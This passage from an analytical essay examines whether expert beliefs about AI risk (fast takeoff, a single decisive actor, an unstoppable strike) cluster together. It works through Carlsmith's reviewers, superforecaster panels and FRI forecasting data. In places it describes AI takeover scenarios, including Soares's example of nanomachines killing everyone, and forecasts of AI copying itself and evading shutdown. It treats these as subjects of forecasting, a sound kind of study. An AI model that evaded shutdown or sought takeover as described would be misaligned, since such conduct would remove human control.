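because z varies from sample to sample in a roughly bell-shaped way, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With ten reviewers that is 0.38. A correlation of 0.81 gives a z of 1.12. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from 0.38 to 1.86, which converts back to correlations of 0.36 and 0.95. If the ten were a random draw from a large population of possible reviewers, intervals made this way would contain the population's true correlation about 95% of the time. They weren't a random draw, since Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the real uncertainty is larger.

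Several correlations between the premises depend heavily on one reviewer, David Thorstad, who gave Alignment Difficulty a probability of 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%. Without him, the correlation between those two premises falls to 0.68, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.93, and the correlation between Timelines and Alignment Difficulty rises to 0.89. The apparent correlation between Incentives and Disempowerment comes entirely from his answers.

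The 0.81 is also the highest of the ten correlations among the five premises, which average 0.27. Two unrelated premises would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.81 about once in 200 tries by chance, but with ten pairs, the odds of finding at least one are closer to 1 in 20. Soares, who is not among the ten reviewers, adds a little support because he fits the pattern. His review gives quick estimates for the six-premise version, including 90% for Alignment Difficulty and 95% for Disempowerment, and adding him raises the correlation to 0.84.

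A plausible reason for the link is that people who think alignment is likely to be hard probably also think the difficulty would be severe. Disempowerment already assumes that alignment is hard, so a reviewer's odds on Alignment Difficulty shouldn't directly affect their odds on Disempowerment. But severity could matter. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith describes how a severe problem would spread. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one is building a misaligned one, and people have no trustworthy systems of comparable ability to defend them. A general attitude, of the kind that could link answers in Field's survey, would explain the correlation equally well.

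### What a high figure for Disempowerment means

Anonymous 1 and Daniel Kokotajlo gave similar probabilities for Disempowerment, 90% and 95%, but very different ones for high-impact failures, 10% and 90%. Anonymous 1 thinks early warnings and corrections will probably prevent such failures, which is consistent with believing that they would probably lead to disempowerment if they happened anyway. Multiplying each reviewer's two probabilities gives a 9% chance for Anonymous 1 and an 86% chance for Kokotajlo that both premises come true once alignment has proved difficult.

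This premise is therefore close to a measure of takeoff speed, since it concerns how likely AI is to go from doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage to taking over entirely. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the range of ability between those two points is narrow, partly because he expects capabilities to rise rapidly, so AI may pass through it before anyone gets a warning. Carlsmith replied that he was considering revising his own figure for Disempowerment to reflect a closer connection between such damage and a full takeover.

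Reviewers may also have meant different things by disempowerment. Aschenbrenner counted mostly catastrophic disempowerment, yet gave only a 50% chance that it would be a catastrophe. Ben Garfinkel wrote in his *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he had trouble picturing which outcomes qualified. He asked whether the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulated human minds dominate the economy, would count, and he could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith agreed that some peaceful versions of such a transition, in which emulations or AIs gain power through trade, were edge cases. These differences may have weakened the correlations.

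The clustering raises the group's average forecast. Multiplying the ten reviewers' mean answers for the five premises gives 6.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the products gives 10.9%. The two highest reviewers account for 70% of that average, and the median reviewer's product is 3.8%.

### What the reviewers say about the three beliefs

The summary table also condenses each reviewer's objections into a few lines. The entries below for Aschenbrenner and Soares draw on their reviews, and the rest draw on the summary. In the rest, "not stated" means that the point isn't in the summary of that person's objections, though it may be in the longer review.

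| Reviewer | Fast takeoff | Single decisive actor | Unstoppable strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Sees it as one of two routes to disaster; expects other advanced AI to arrive well before dangerous systems | Doubts it; expects many AIs and states to check one another | Doubts it; expects people to stop a rogue system |
| Soares | Leans towards rapid gains in capability | Not stated outright; thinks one capable enough system could kill everyone | Thinks the case for it is close to settled |
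| Kokotajlo | Not stated | Not stated | Thinks disempowerment very likely after a major failure |
| Levinstein | Not stated | Wants more on the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs | Thinks humans may have advantages other than intelligence |
| Lifland | Not stated | Wants more weight on problems that many actors create | Not stated |
| Thorstad | Not stated | Not stated | Doubts that disempowerment would be permanent |
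| Anonymous 1 | Not stated | Expects far fewer actors to be able to build APS systems than to emit carbon | Expects warnings and corrections to prevent major failures |
| Anonymous 2 | Not stated | Not stated | Thinks human misuse of AI might prompt early corrections |
| Garfinkel, Nanda, Tarsney, Wallace | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Aschenbrenner and Soares address speed, and only they come close to covering all three beliefs. Aschenbrenner doubts the whole story and Soares leans towards most of it, as we would expect if the beliefs clustered. But two reviewers are far too few to show a pattern.

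Aschenbrenner explicitly links a takeover to a sudden takeoff. He writes that the case for a takeover tends to assume "a unipolar AI, something along the lines of AI 'foom'", where "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. He thinks "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in today's world. But he expects a world in which the United States Navy could stop shipments of computer chips to a rogue system, missiles could destroy its data centres, and specialised defensive AIs could counter its hacking. The other route to disaster he considers is a long deception by many AI systems at once, which he finds implausible.

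Soares starts with the idea that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. His example is an AI that designs tiny machines, which spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at the same time. He thinks the main obstacle to building them is the high-quality thinking required, since an AI could earn money anonymously and hire people online for the physical work. He also thinks abilities may jump, because an AI that gets 90% of the way to a working design doesn't get 90% of the power.

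Carlsmith disputed the jump, pointing out that the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and then improved steadily. He also thought it was harder to explain how an AI would gain a decisive advantage without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares answered that those three, along with ways of hacking human minds and unknown exploits in physics, are easily enough.

Soares and Aschenbrenner seem to agree that a sudden leap to very powerful AI would probably be fatal, but disagree about whether to expect one. Similarly, Christiano and Bostrom agreed that a fast takeoff would lead to a decisive advantage, but disagreed about whether to expect one. However, Soares relies on speed less than this suggests. He thinks humanity's survival depends much more on how well people have prepared by the time the final stage starts than on whether that stage lasts three months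 or three years.

Carlsmith then asked Soares how optimistic he would be in worlds where takeoff was slower, or where a decisive advantage over everyone else was harder to get. The answer could have shown how strongly these beliefs are linked in one person's mind. According to the published summary of his reply, Soares finds the case for such an advantage "pretty open-and-shut". The summary gives no odds for the other worlds.

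Carlsmith treats these beliefs as less connected than either of them does. His argument doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single winner, but he considers a single winner plausible at a range of takeoff speeds, because an actor with a realistic lead might be able to turn it into a decisive advantage. He thought the gap between his 5% estimate and Soares's 77% came from his being more optimistic about many variables, including takeoff speed, the ease of getting a decisive advantage, how hard alignment is and how competently society would respond.

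### Does multiplying six premises make the total too low?

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's method because of what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. He says people like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they put each step of an argument near 50%, and the probability of an n-step argument then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ however strong the argument is. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between them.

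The arithmetic of conditional probability is sound. Soares's point is that people don't condition enough. If the first few steps of a story come true, whatever made them true is probably pushing the later steps as well, and the later probabilities should be very high. A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some hidden factor is present. If it is, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every premise has a probability of 50%. These are the correct probabilities for each premise once all the earlier ones have turned out true:

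| Premise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given the earlier ones | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

They multiply to 27%. A forecaster who overlooked the shared cause and left every premise at 50% would get 1.6%.

The ten reviewers' average answers don't climb like this. For the five premises in order, they are 57%, 69%, 50%, 61% and 55%. Soares warns about this pattern, but it would also appear if the premises were largely unrelated. Allowing for rounding, nine of the ten reviewers gave overall figures that match the product of their own answers. The exception is Kokotajlo, whose six answers multiply to 44% but whose overall figure is 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, for reasons related to this fallacy.

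Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. In his replies to Soares, he says that some arguments do need many separate things to happen. His example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks breaking that prediction into parts is the right way to see how unlikely it is. Where a common cause links the premises, he would rather name the cause and give it its own probability. He also doubts that three steps are too many for an argument that requires AI to arrive, alignment to be a real problem and people to fail to solve it.

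Carlsmith suggested three possible common causes. One was that Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about things in general, another was "fast/concentrated take-off", and a third, more tentative one was that civilisation is incompetent. The second combines two of the three beliefs, speed and concentration, and Carlsmith did not estimate how much of the correlation it would explain. He added that the difficulty of alignment seems unrelated in fact to when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds, so a link between people's beliefs about these would come mostly from whom they trust. The correlation of 0.89 between Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, with Thorstad excluded, would fit that explanation.

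The total could also be too low because a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith addressed this in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his forum post announcing the report. He thought the scenarios most likely to be missed were people deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He did not think these made up more than about half of the risk, and even if they made up half, his total would only double.

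Carlsmith had also tried restating the argument as a case for survival, which gave 95%. Soares pointed out that this version has the opposite bias. Survival requires only one of the premises to fail, so six uncertain premises push its probability towards 63 in 64. He suggested also writing a conjunctive case for survival, for example that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, alignment has to be fairly easy, and researchers have to take it seriously. Middling probabilities for those three conditions would make survival look unlikely. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but said its weak point would be the claim that humanity needs all three.

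Splitting a question into steps can also correct overestimates. A forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's post said that forecasters often use the technique because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and to raise their odds too far when they see an early sign of one. The longest chain this commenter remembered using had four steps.

Soares's own quick estimates are a small test of his complaint. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he knew about the problem and was trying to avoid it. The bias is probably real, but eight percentage points is too small a difference to explain Carlsmith's 5%, and most of the disagreement is about the premises themselves.

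### The superforecasters

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. These are the panel's medians alongside Carlsmith's own figures:

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
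| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Overall | 1% | 5% |

The panel was more inclined than Carlsmith to accept the first three premises and much less inclined to accept the last three. The typical superforecaster thought that dangerous systems would probably be possible, profitable and hard to align, and that people would deal with them anyway. If a single attitude to AI risk determined every answer, a group that found alignment harder than Carlsmith did should also have found disempowerment more likely. Comparing the panel with one person can't show how the answers were correlated within the panel, but it does show that a high figure for Alignment Difficulty can occur without a high figure for Disempowerment.

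The panel's six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of its overall figure of 1%. Clustering looks like the obvious explanation, since it makes a product of averages too low. But that rule is about means, and these are medians. Here are two imaginary panels of three forecasters, each giving probabilities for two claims:

| Forecaster | Clustered panel | Product | Mixed panel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
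| 1 | 10%, 10% | 1% | 10%, 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 20%, 20% | 4% | 20%, 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 90%, 90% | 81% | 90%, 10% | 9% |
| **Mean** | **40%, 40%** | **29%** | **40%, 40%** | **10%** |
| **Median** | **20%, 20%** | **4%** | **20%, 20%** | **9%** |

In the clustered panel, the mean product is 29%, well above the 16% you get by multiplying the two means. The median product is 4%, the same as multiplying the two medians. The mixed panel's median product is 9%, more than twice the clustered panel's.

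The same thing would happen with 21 forecasters and six premises. If they all ranked in the same order on every premise, the same person would be in the middle each time, and that person's product would be both the median product and the product of the medians. Perfect clustering would leave no gap between the two, so the gap isn't evidence of clustering. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median product, as it is among Carlsmith's ten reviewers, where the figures for the first five premises are 11% and 3.8%.

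There are other possible reasons for the panel's higher overall figure:

- **Distrust of multiplication.** Good Judgment added a question about the multi-stage fallacy to the superforecasters' survey, so they had a reason to think about it. Some may have adjusted their totals upwards, as Kokotajlo did.
- **Rounding.** A forecaster whose answers multiply to 0.2% may have entered 1% because it looked like the smallest sensible number.
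- **Other scenarios.** The question covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, but some forecasters may have included others.
- **Weak conditioning.** Someone asked for the chance of disempowerment, given four earlier developments, may give something closer to its chance overall. That would make the product too low, and a separate overall judgement would not have the same problem.

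In answer to a supplementary question, the panel estimated a higher risk, a 6% probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The longer deadline probably accounts for part of the difference between 6% and 1%. The panel gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half its figure for Timelines, so the forecasters evidently thought APS systems would be easier to achieve than AGI.

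Carlsmith wrote that the panel's arguments hadn't changed his views much and that he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on such distant questions. The individual forecasts are in a public spreadsheet, so anyone can check whether the panel shows the strongest result from the earlier reviewers, a correlation of 0.81 between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. If the correlation were the same among these 21 people, its 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.92, compared with 0.36 to 0.95 for the original ten.

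## What do forecasting tournaments show about linked beliefs?

Forecasters who expect explosive economic growth also tend to expect an AI catastrophe, but fewer than half of them think the growth would make the catastrophe more likely. Both findings come from a 2023 project in which 22 people with opposed views on AI risk gave *conditional forecasts*, their probability of a catastrophe if some other event happens first. Such forecasts are the most direct evidence of how one person connects two beliefs. None of the project's questions was about a single decisive actor, so the answers can't show whether people who expect one also tend to expect explosive growth and catastrophe.

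### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers estimated the chances of human extinction and of lesser catastrophes. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. These were the median answers for AI by 2100:

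| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Other questions were about capabilities, such as when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or whether Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. None of these is about takeoff speed or the number of actors. The extinction question comes closest to loss of control, but someone could cause extinction by misusing an obedient AI, and people could lose control without going extinct.

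Experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI progress while disagreeing about extinction, which suggests that expecting quick progress and expecting extinction are only loosely connected. But the published comparison is between groups, so the two beliefs could still be correlated among the individuals in each group.

Experts also gave higher odds than superforecasters to every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war and biological threats, although the gap was widest for AI. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from differences in general pessimism. The individual forecasts are public, so researchers testing whether two beliefs about AI are linked could adjust for this pessimism by calculating a partial correlation that controls for each person's forecast for nuclear war.

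### Eleven against eleven

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project that FRI ran after the tournament, in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the tournament, the eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They recruited the concerned group through a wider search and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

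The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other's main arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly moved:

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start (median) | End (median) | Range at the end |
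|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, a reason that had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out weeks before the project began.

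Another participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to worlds in which an AI takes over but people survive, which they thought about 10% likely. The question counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so permanent AI rule over eight billion people would not have qualified. Someone who is sure that an unstoppable strike is coming could therefore still give a low answer if they expect people to survive it.

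### How to score a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen, P(C), and their probability of an existential catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). Together with their overall probability of catastrophe, P(U), these imply a forecast for the case where the event doesn't happen:

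P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The *value of information* is the amount a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from finding out whether the event happened. It weights the size of each possible change of mind by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

D uses base-10 logarithms to measure how far a new forecast q is from an old forecast p. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

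One of their examples is Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast of a catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. The two changes have sizes of 0.00797 and 0.00267, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217. The question about AI avoiding shutdown scores about 2% of that, which made it one of the better questions.

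Skeptics can't score high on this measure. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is the amount by which two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Two participants, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, show how it works:

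| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake puts the chance that METR will find these abilities at 15%, and Yael puts it at 31.5%. The method combines these into 22%. On average, they expect the gap between them to narrow by about one point, entirely because Yael would worry less if METR did not find the abilities. This question was expected to narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

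### Which cruxes mattered, and were any about speed or control?

Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would learn most if superforecasters raised their forecasts of extinction to at least 5%. The median concerned participant would learn most if three of five named alignment researchers halved their forecasts, but the median skeptic would learn nothing from that. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that people's beliefs can be linked because of whom they trust.

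Three of the questions touch on speed. The table gives the median answers to these and to the METR question:

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for leading performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 32% / 23% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
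| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI and deploys it without permission, by 2030 | 10% | 30% / 21% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 26% / 20% | 2% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, by 2030 | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |

The first event comes closest to a fast takeoff. Participants tended to read it as a sign that AI was improving itself, and nearly all thought it would be bad news. Among the concerned participants, only a major war and a series of escalating AI disasters would have led to a higher median forecast. The question still scored poorly for value of information, partly because hardly anyone expected such a jump by 2030, so the low score doesn't mean that people think speed is irrelevant.

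The growth question is a rough proxy for takeoff speed. At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years, so growth could exceed that rate and still be much too slow for a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

None of the 37 questions is about one system or group gaining control. The two that come near are whether information technology and communications companies will make up more than 70% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and whether one of the top four AI laboratories will be in a country that isn't a democracy. Many rival companies could share that 70%. The METR question comes nearest to an unstoppable strike, but an AI that can avoid being switched off may still be very far from able to defeat everyone.

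Outside the cruxes, participants estimated when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, although both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. Skeptics attributed the delay to a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that nobody would deploy the systems widely. This disagreement is probably at least partly about takeoff speed. Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI is far beyond humans among the main causes of the dispute, and say the long delay skeptics expect needs more research.

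The written comments do link all three beliefs. After the project, organisers asked participants for the best skeptical arguments. A concerned participant they call Stella wrote that most stories of extinction assume one AI that is much smarter than all other agents, including other AIs. If progress is smooth, she argued, many AIs will be nearly as capable as the best one, and they will have reasons to stop it from breaking into military computers, for example. In this argument, slow takeoff leads to many actors, and those actors can stop a strike. Blake similarly suggested that separate national military AI systems might act as a firewall against a rogue one. Two comments are too few to show how common this reasoning was.

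### What conditional forecasts reveal about one person

Rosenberg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between participants' forecasts of catastrophe and of growth above 15%. This correlation, which is all an ordinary survey would provide, does not show that people expect a catastrophe because they expect explosive growth, though readers would naturally conclude that.

The conditional forecasts contradict this. Ten of the 22 participants thought that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Among the concerned, who gave the growth much higher odds, six of the eleven thought it would lower the risk. Here are two of them:

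| | Chance of growth above 15% | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

Vincent thinks that an AI good enough to transform the economy would have much in common with one that could end the world. Stella points out that the question excludes output from AI that humans don't control, so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. She finds it hard to see how a catastrophe would follow. If the growth happens, Vincent thinks a catastrophe is about four times as likely, and Stella thinks it is about a twentieth as likely. A survey that recorded only their overall answers, in the first and last columns, would not show this difference.

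The forecasts are limited evidence even of what individuals believe. Most participants seem to have treated each event as a clue about the kind of world they would be in, so they could forecast a higher risk after an event without thinking the event itself was dangerous. New AI regulation, for example, could be a sign that something alarming had happened.

The answers may also be unstable. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. The median forecast among concerned participants was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical one. Basic inconsistency was rare, however. The researchers dropped six of the 647 sets of forecasts because they contradicted themselves and seven because they had implausible implications.

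The main gap in this evidence on clustering is that every conditional forecast was about catastrophe, so nobody estimated the probability of one crux given that another had happened. Good Judgment's superforecasters, by contrast, forecast each of Carlsmith's premises conditional on the ones before it. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the gap in its summary of the project. It expects the cruxes to be related, since a world in which METR finds power-seeking is more likely to be one in which AI can write and deploy AI, but it doesn't know how strongly.

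### Why recruiting opposed groups inflates correlations

The 0.72 figure is also a poor guide to AI experts in general, because FRI chose people from the two ends of the debate and left out the middle. Suppose 1,000 experts accept or reject each of two beliefs, A and B. Alarmed experts accept each belief 80% of the time, undecided experts 50% and relaxed experts 20%, and within each group the two answers are unrelated.

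| | People | Accept A | Accept B | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Undecided | 800 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Relaxed | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **500** | **500** | **268** |
| **Alarmed and relaxed only** | **200** | **100** | **100** | **68** |

Across all 1,000 people, the correlation is (0.268 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.07, which is almost zero. If an organiser recruits only the alarmed and the relaxed, the correlation is (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.36, five times as high, though nobody has changed their mind. It rises because the sample excludes the 800 people whose answers showed no pattern.

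A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between the skeptics and the concerned would produce most of the 0.72 correlation even if the two forecasts were unrelated within each group. When two groups are the same size and the answers are unrelated within each, the overall correlation is the product of each answer's correlation with group membership. The researchers list the catastrophe forecasts person by person, and the correlation of those forecasts with membership is about 0.75. For the growth forecasts, they give only each group's average (41.6% and 2.5%) and range (15% to 75% and 0.1% to 11.2%), which put the correlation with membership somewhere between 0.68 and 0.90. The gap alone would therefore produce a correlation between about 0.5 and 0.7.

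Recruiting by opinion can instead weaken the correlation within each group, as it may have done at the summit on existential risk. Among experts as a whole, the correlation could be higher than within either group and lower than across both groups combined.

### What the individual forecasts could still show

Rosenberg and colleagues link to a replication package with the data and code behind their analysis, which used each person's forecasts. A reader could use those forecasts to calculate how strongly the answers on sudden efficiency gains, AI that writes AI and the METR question correlate within each group, the skeptics and the concerned. That would avoid the inflation from pooling the groups, but the estimates would be imprecise. With eleven people in a group, answers to two unrelated questions will usually have a correlation between −0.6 and 0.6, and averaging the two groups' correlations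 narrows this range only to about ±0.45.

The result would also depend on the choice of scale. The skeptics' final forecasts of catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold difference that almost disappears on an ordinary percentage scale. Two or three people near 2% would then determine the result. Using the logarithm of each forecast's odds would weight the forecasters more equally.

A more interesting test would use the conditional forecasts. One could calculate how much a sudden efficiency gain would raise each person's estimated odds of a catastrophe, do the same for the METR finding, and see whether those who react strongly to one also react strongly to the other. This would show whether people who think speed is dangerous also think AI evading human control is dangerous, but not whether they expect the two to happen together.

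Separate forecasts put only loose limits on how likely a person thinks two events are to happen together. Someone who gives one event 15% and another 25% could consistently give both together anything from 0% to 15%. If they think the events are unrelated, they should say 3.75%, but if they think the first can't happen without the second, they should say 15%. The separate forecasts can't show which of these the person believes. This project also can't show what forecasters believed about a single decisive actor, because nobody forecast one.

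### The standing panel

FRI's newer expert panel avoids some of these problems because the organisers survey the same people repeatedly and don't recruit them from two opposed camps. Its fourth wave, which included the questions on AI research and company valuations mentioned earlier, comes closest to covering speed and concentration together.

Surveying the same people repeatedly could make the panel more useful than any one-off survey. If a panel member raises their odds of a fast takeoff between two waves, the organisers can check whether that person's odds of a single decisive actor also rise. A person's general optimism or pessimism probably changes slowly, so comparing their answers across waves would largely cancel it out. News that affects both beliefs could still create a link, and answers would have to change by more than people's ordinary inconsistency.

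Neither the 2023 cruxes nor the panel's questions on AI research cover all three beliefs, about a single actor, an unstoppable strike and takeoff speed. To test whether these beliefs go together, FRI would have to add separate questions about the first two and repeat them alongside one about takeoff speed. Asking people to forecast the first two assuming rapid automation of AI research would also show how each person connects them to speed.

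## Can the existing data show clustering at all?

The existing data can show clustering only for pairs of beliefs, and only roughly. No one has asked the same people separate questions about a fast takeoff, a single decisive actor and an unstoppable strike, so we can't count how many hold all three beliefs. The 79 sets of likelihood ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected, which cover speed and the number of developers, come closest. Even three perfect questions would give a misleading correlation if people's answers were unstable, or if the people who replied differed from those who didn't.

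### When different people answer different questions

Suppose three surveys each measure one belief in a separate sample of AI researchers. They find that 30% accept a fast takeoff, 30% a single decisive actor and 20% an unstoppable strike. Anyone who holds all three beliefs must be among the 20% who accept the strike, so at most 20% can hold all three.

For the lower limit, count the rejections. The first belief has 70% against it, the second 70% and the third 80%, which makes 220% in total. If the rejections were spread out as widely as possible, they would cover everyone at least once, so it is possible that nobody holds all three beliefs. Statisticians call these limits the *Fréchet bounds*, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For shares a, b and c they are

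max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ share holding all three ≤ min(a, b, c)

If the beliefs were unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8% of people would hold all three. The surveys are therefore compatible with anything from no overlap to eleven times the overlap expected by chance. Larger samples would not narrow this range, because the missing information is which answers came from the same person. The bounds become useful only when each belief has majority support. With shares of 90%, 90% and 80%, at least 60% of people hold all three.

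Asking each person two of the three questions would give a correlation for every pair, but it still wouldn't show how many people hold the whole set. Here are two imaginary groups of 100 people:

| Beliefs held | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 |
| Fast takeoff and single actor only | 0 | 10 |
| Fast takeoff and strike only | 0 | 10 |
| Single actor and strike only | 0 | 10 |
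| Fast takeoff only | 20 | 10 |
| Single actor only | 20 | 10 |
| Strike only | 10 | 0 |
| None | 40 | 50 |

In each group, 30 people accept a fast takeoff, 30 a single actor and 20 a strike, and exactly 10 people hold each pair of beliefs. The two groups therefore have the same pairwise correlations. But a tenth of the first group holds all three beliefs, and nobody in the second group does.

Comparing separate samples can even produce impossible results. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The median was 5% among the 1,321 people who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% among the 661 who estimated the chance that losing control of AI would do so. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so nobody could consistently think it more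 likely than all the ways combined, and subtracting the medians would give the other ways a probability of −5%.

More recent work has the same gap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks in late 2025, including extreme centralisation of power and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Both ranked among the five most severe. But experts rated the severity and likelihood only of risks within their own expertise, so those who judged one of these two risks did not necessarily judge the other. The data are public, so a reader could check how many judged both.

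### How noise weakens a correlation

The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from lasting differences between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest is noise, such as a misread word or a guess that would have been different the next day. If the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in another, it adds nothing to the covariance between them. But it does make each set of answers more spread out, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. So

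observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.5 and 0.6, the survey will show a correlation of about 0.7 × √0.3 = 0.38. Most readers would call 0.7 strong clustering and 0.38 a modest link. Adding respondents makes the estimate of 0.38 more precise but doesn't move it closer to 0.7.

Researchers can estimate reliability with a retest, asking the same people the same question twice. If nobody's real view has changed, the correlation between the two answers equals the reliability.

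The only retest in the AI surveys so far seems to be by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, received 84 replies and matched 49 of them to the earlier answers. The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change in so small a sample. A group's forecast can stay the same while its members change their minds in opposite directions, so estimating reliability would require correlating each person's 2016 and 2019 answers.

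Other results suggest that the answers are quite noisy:

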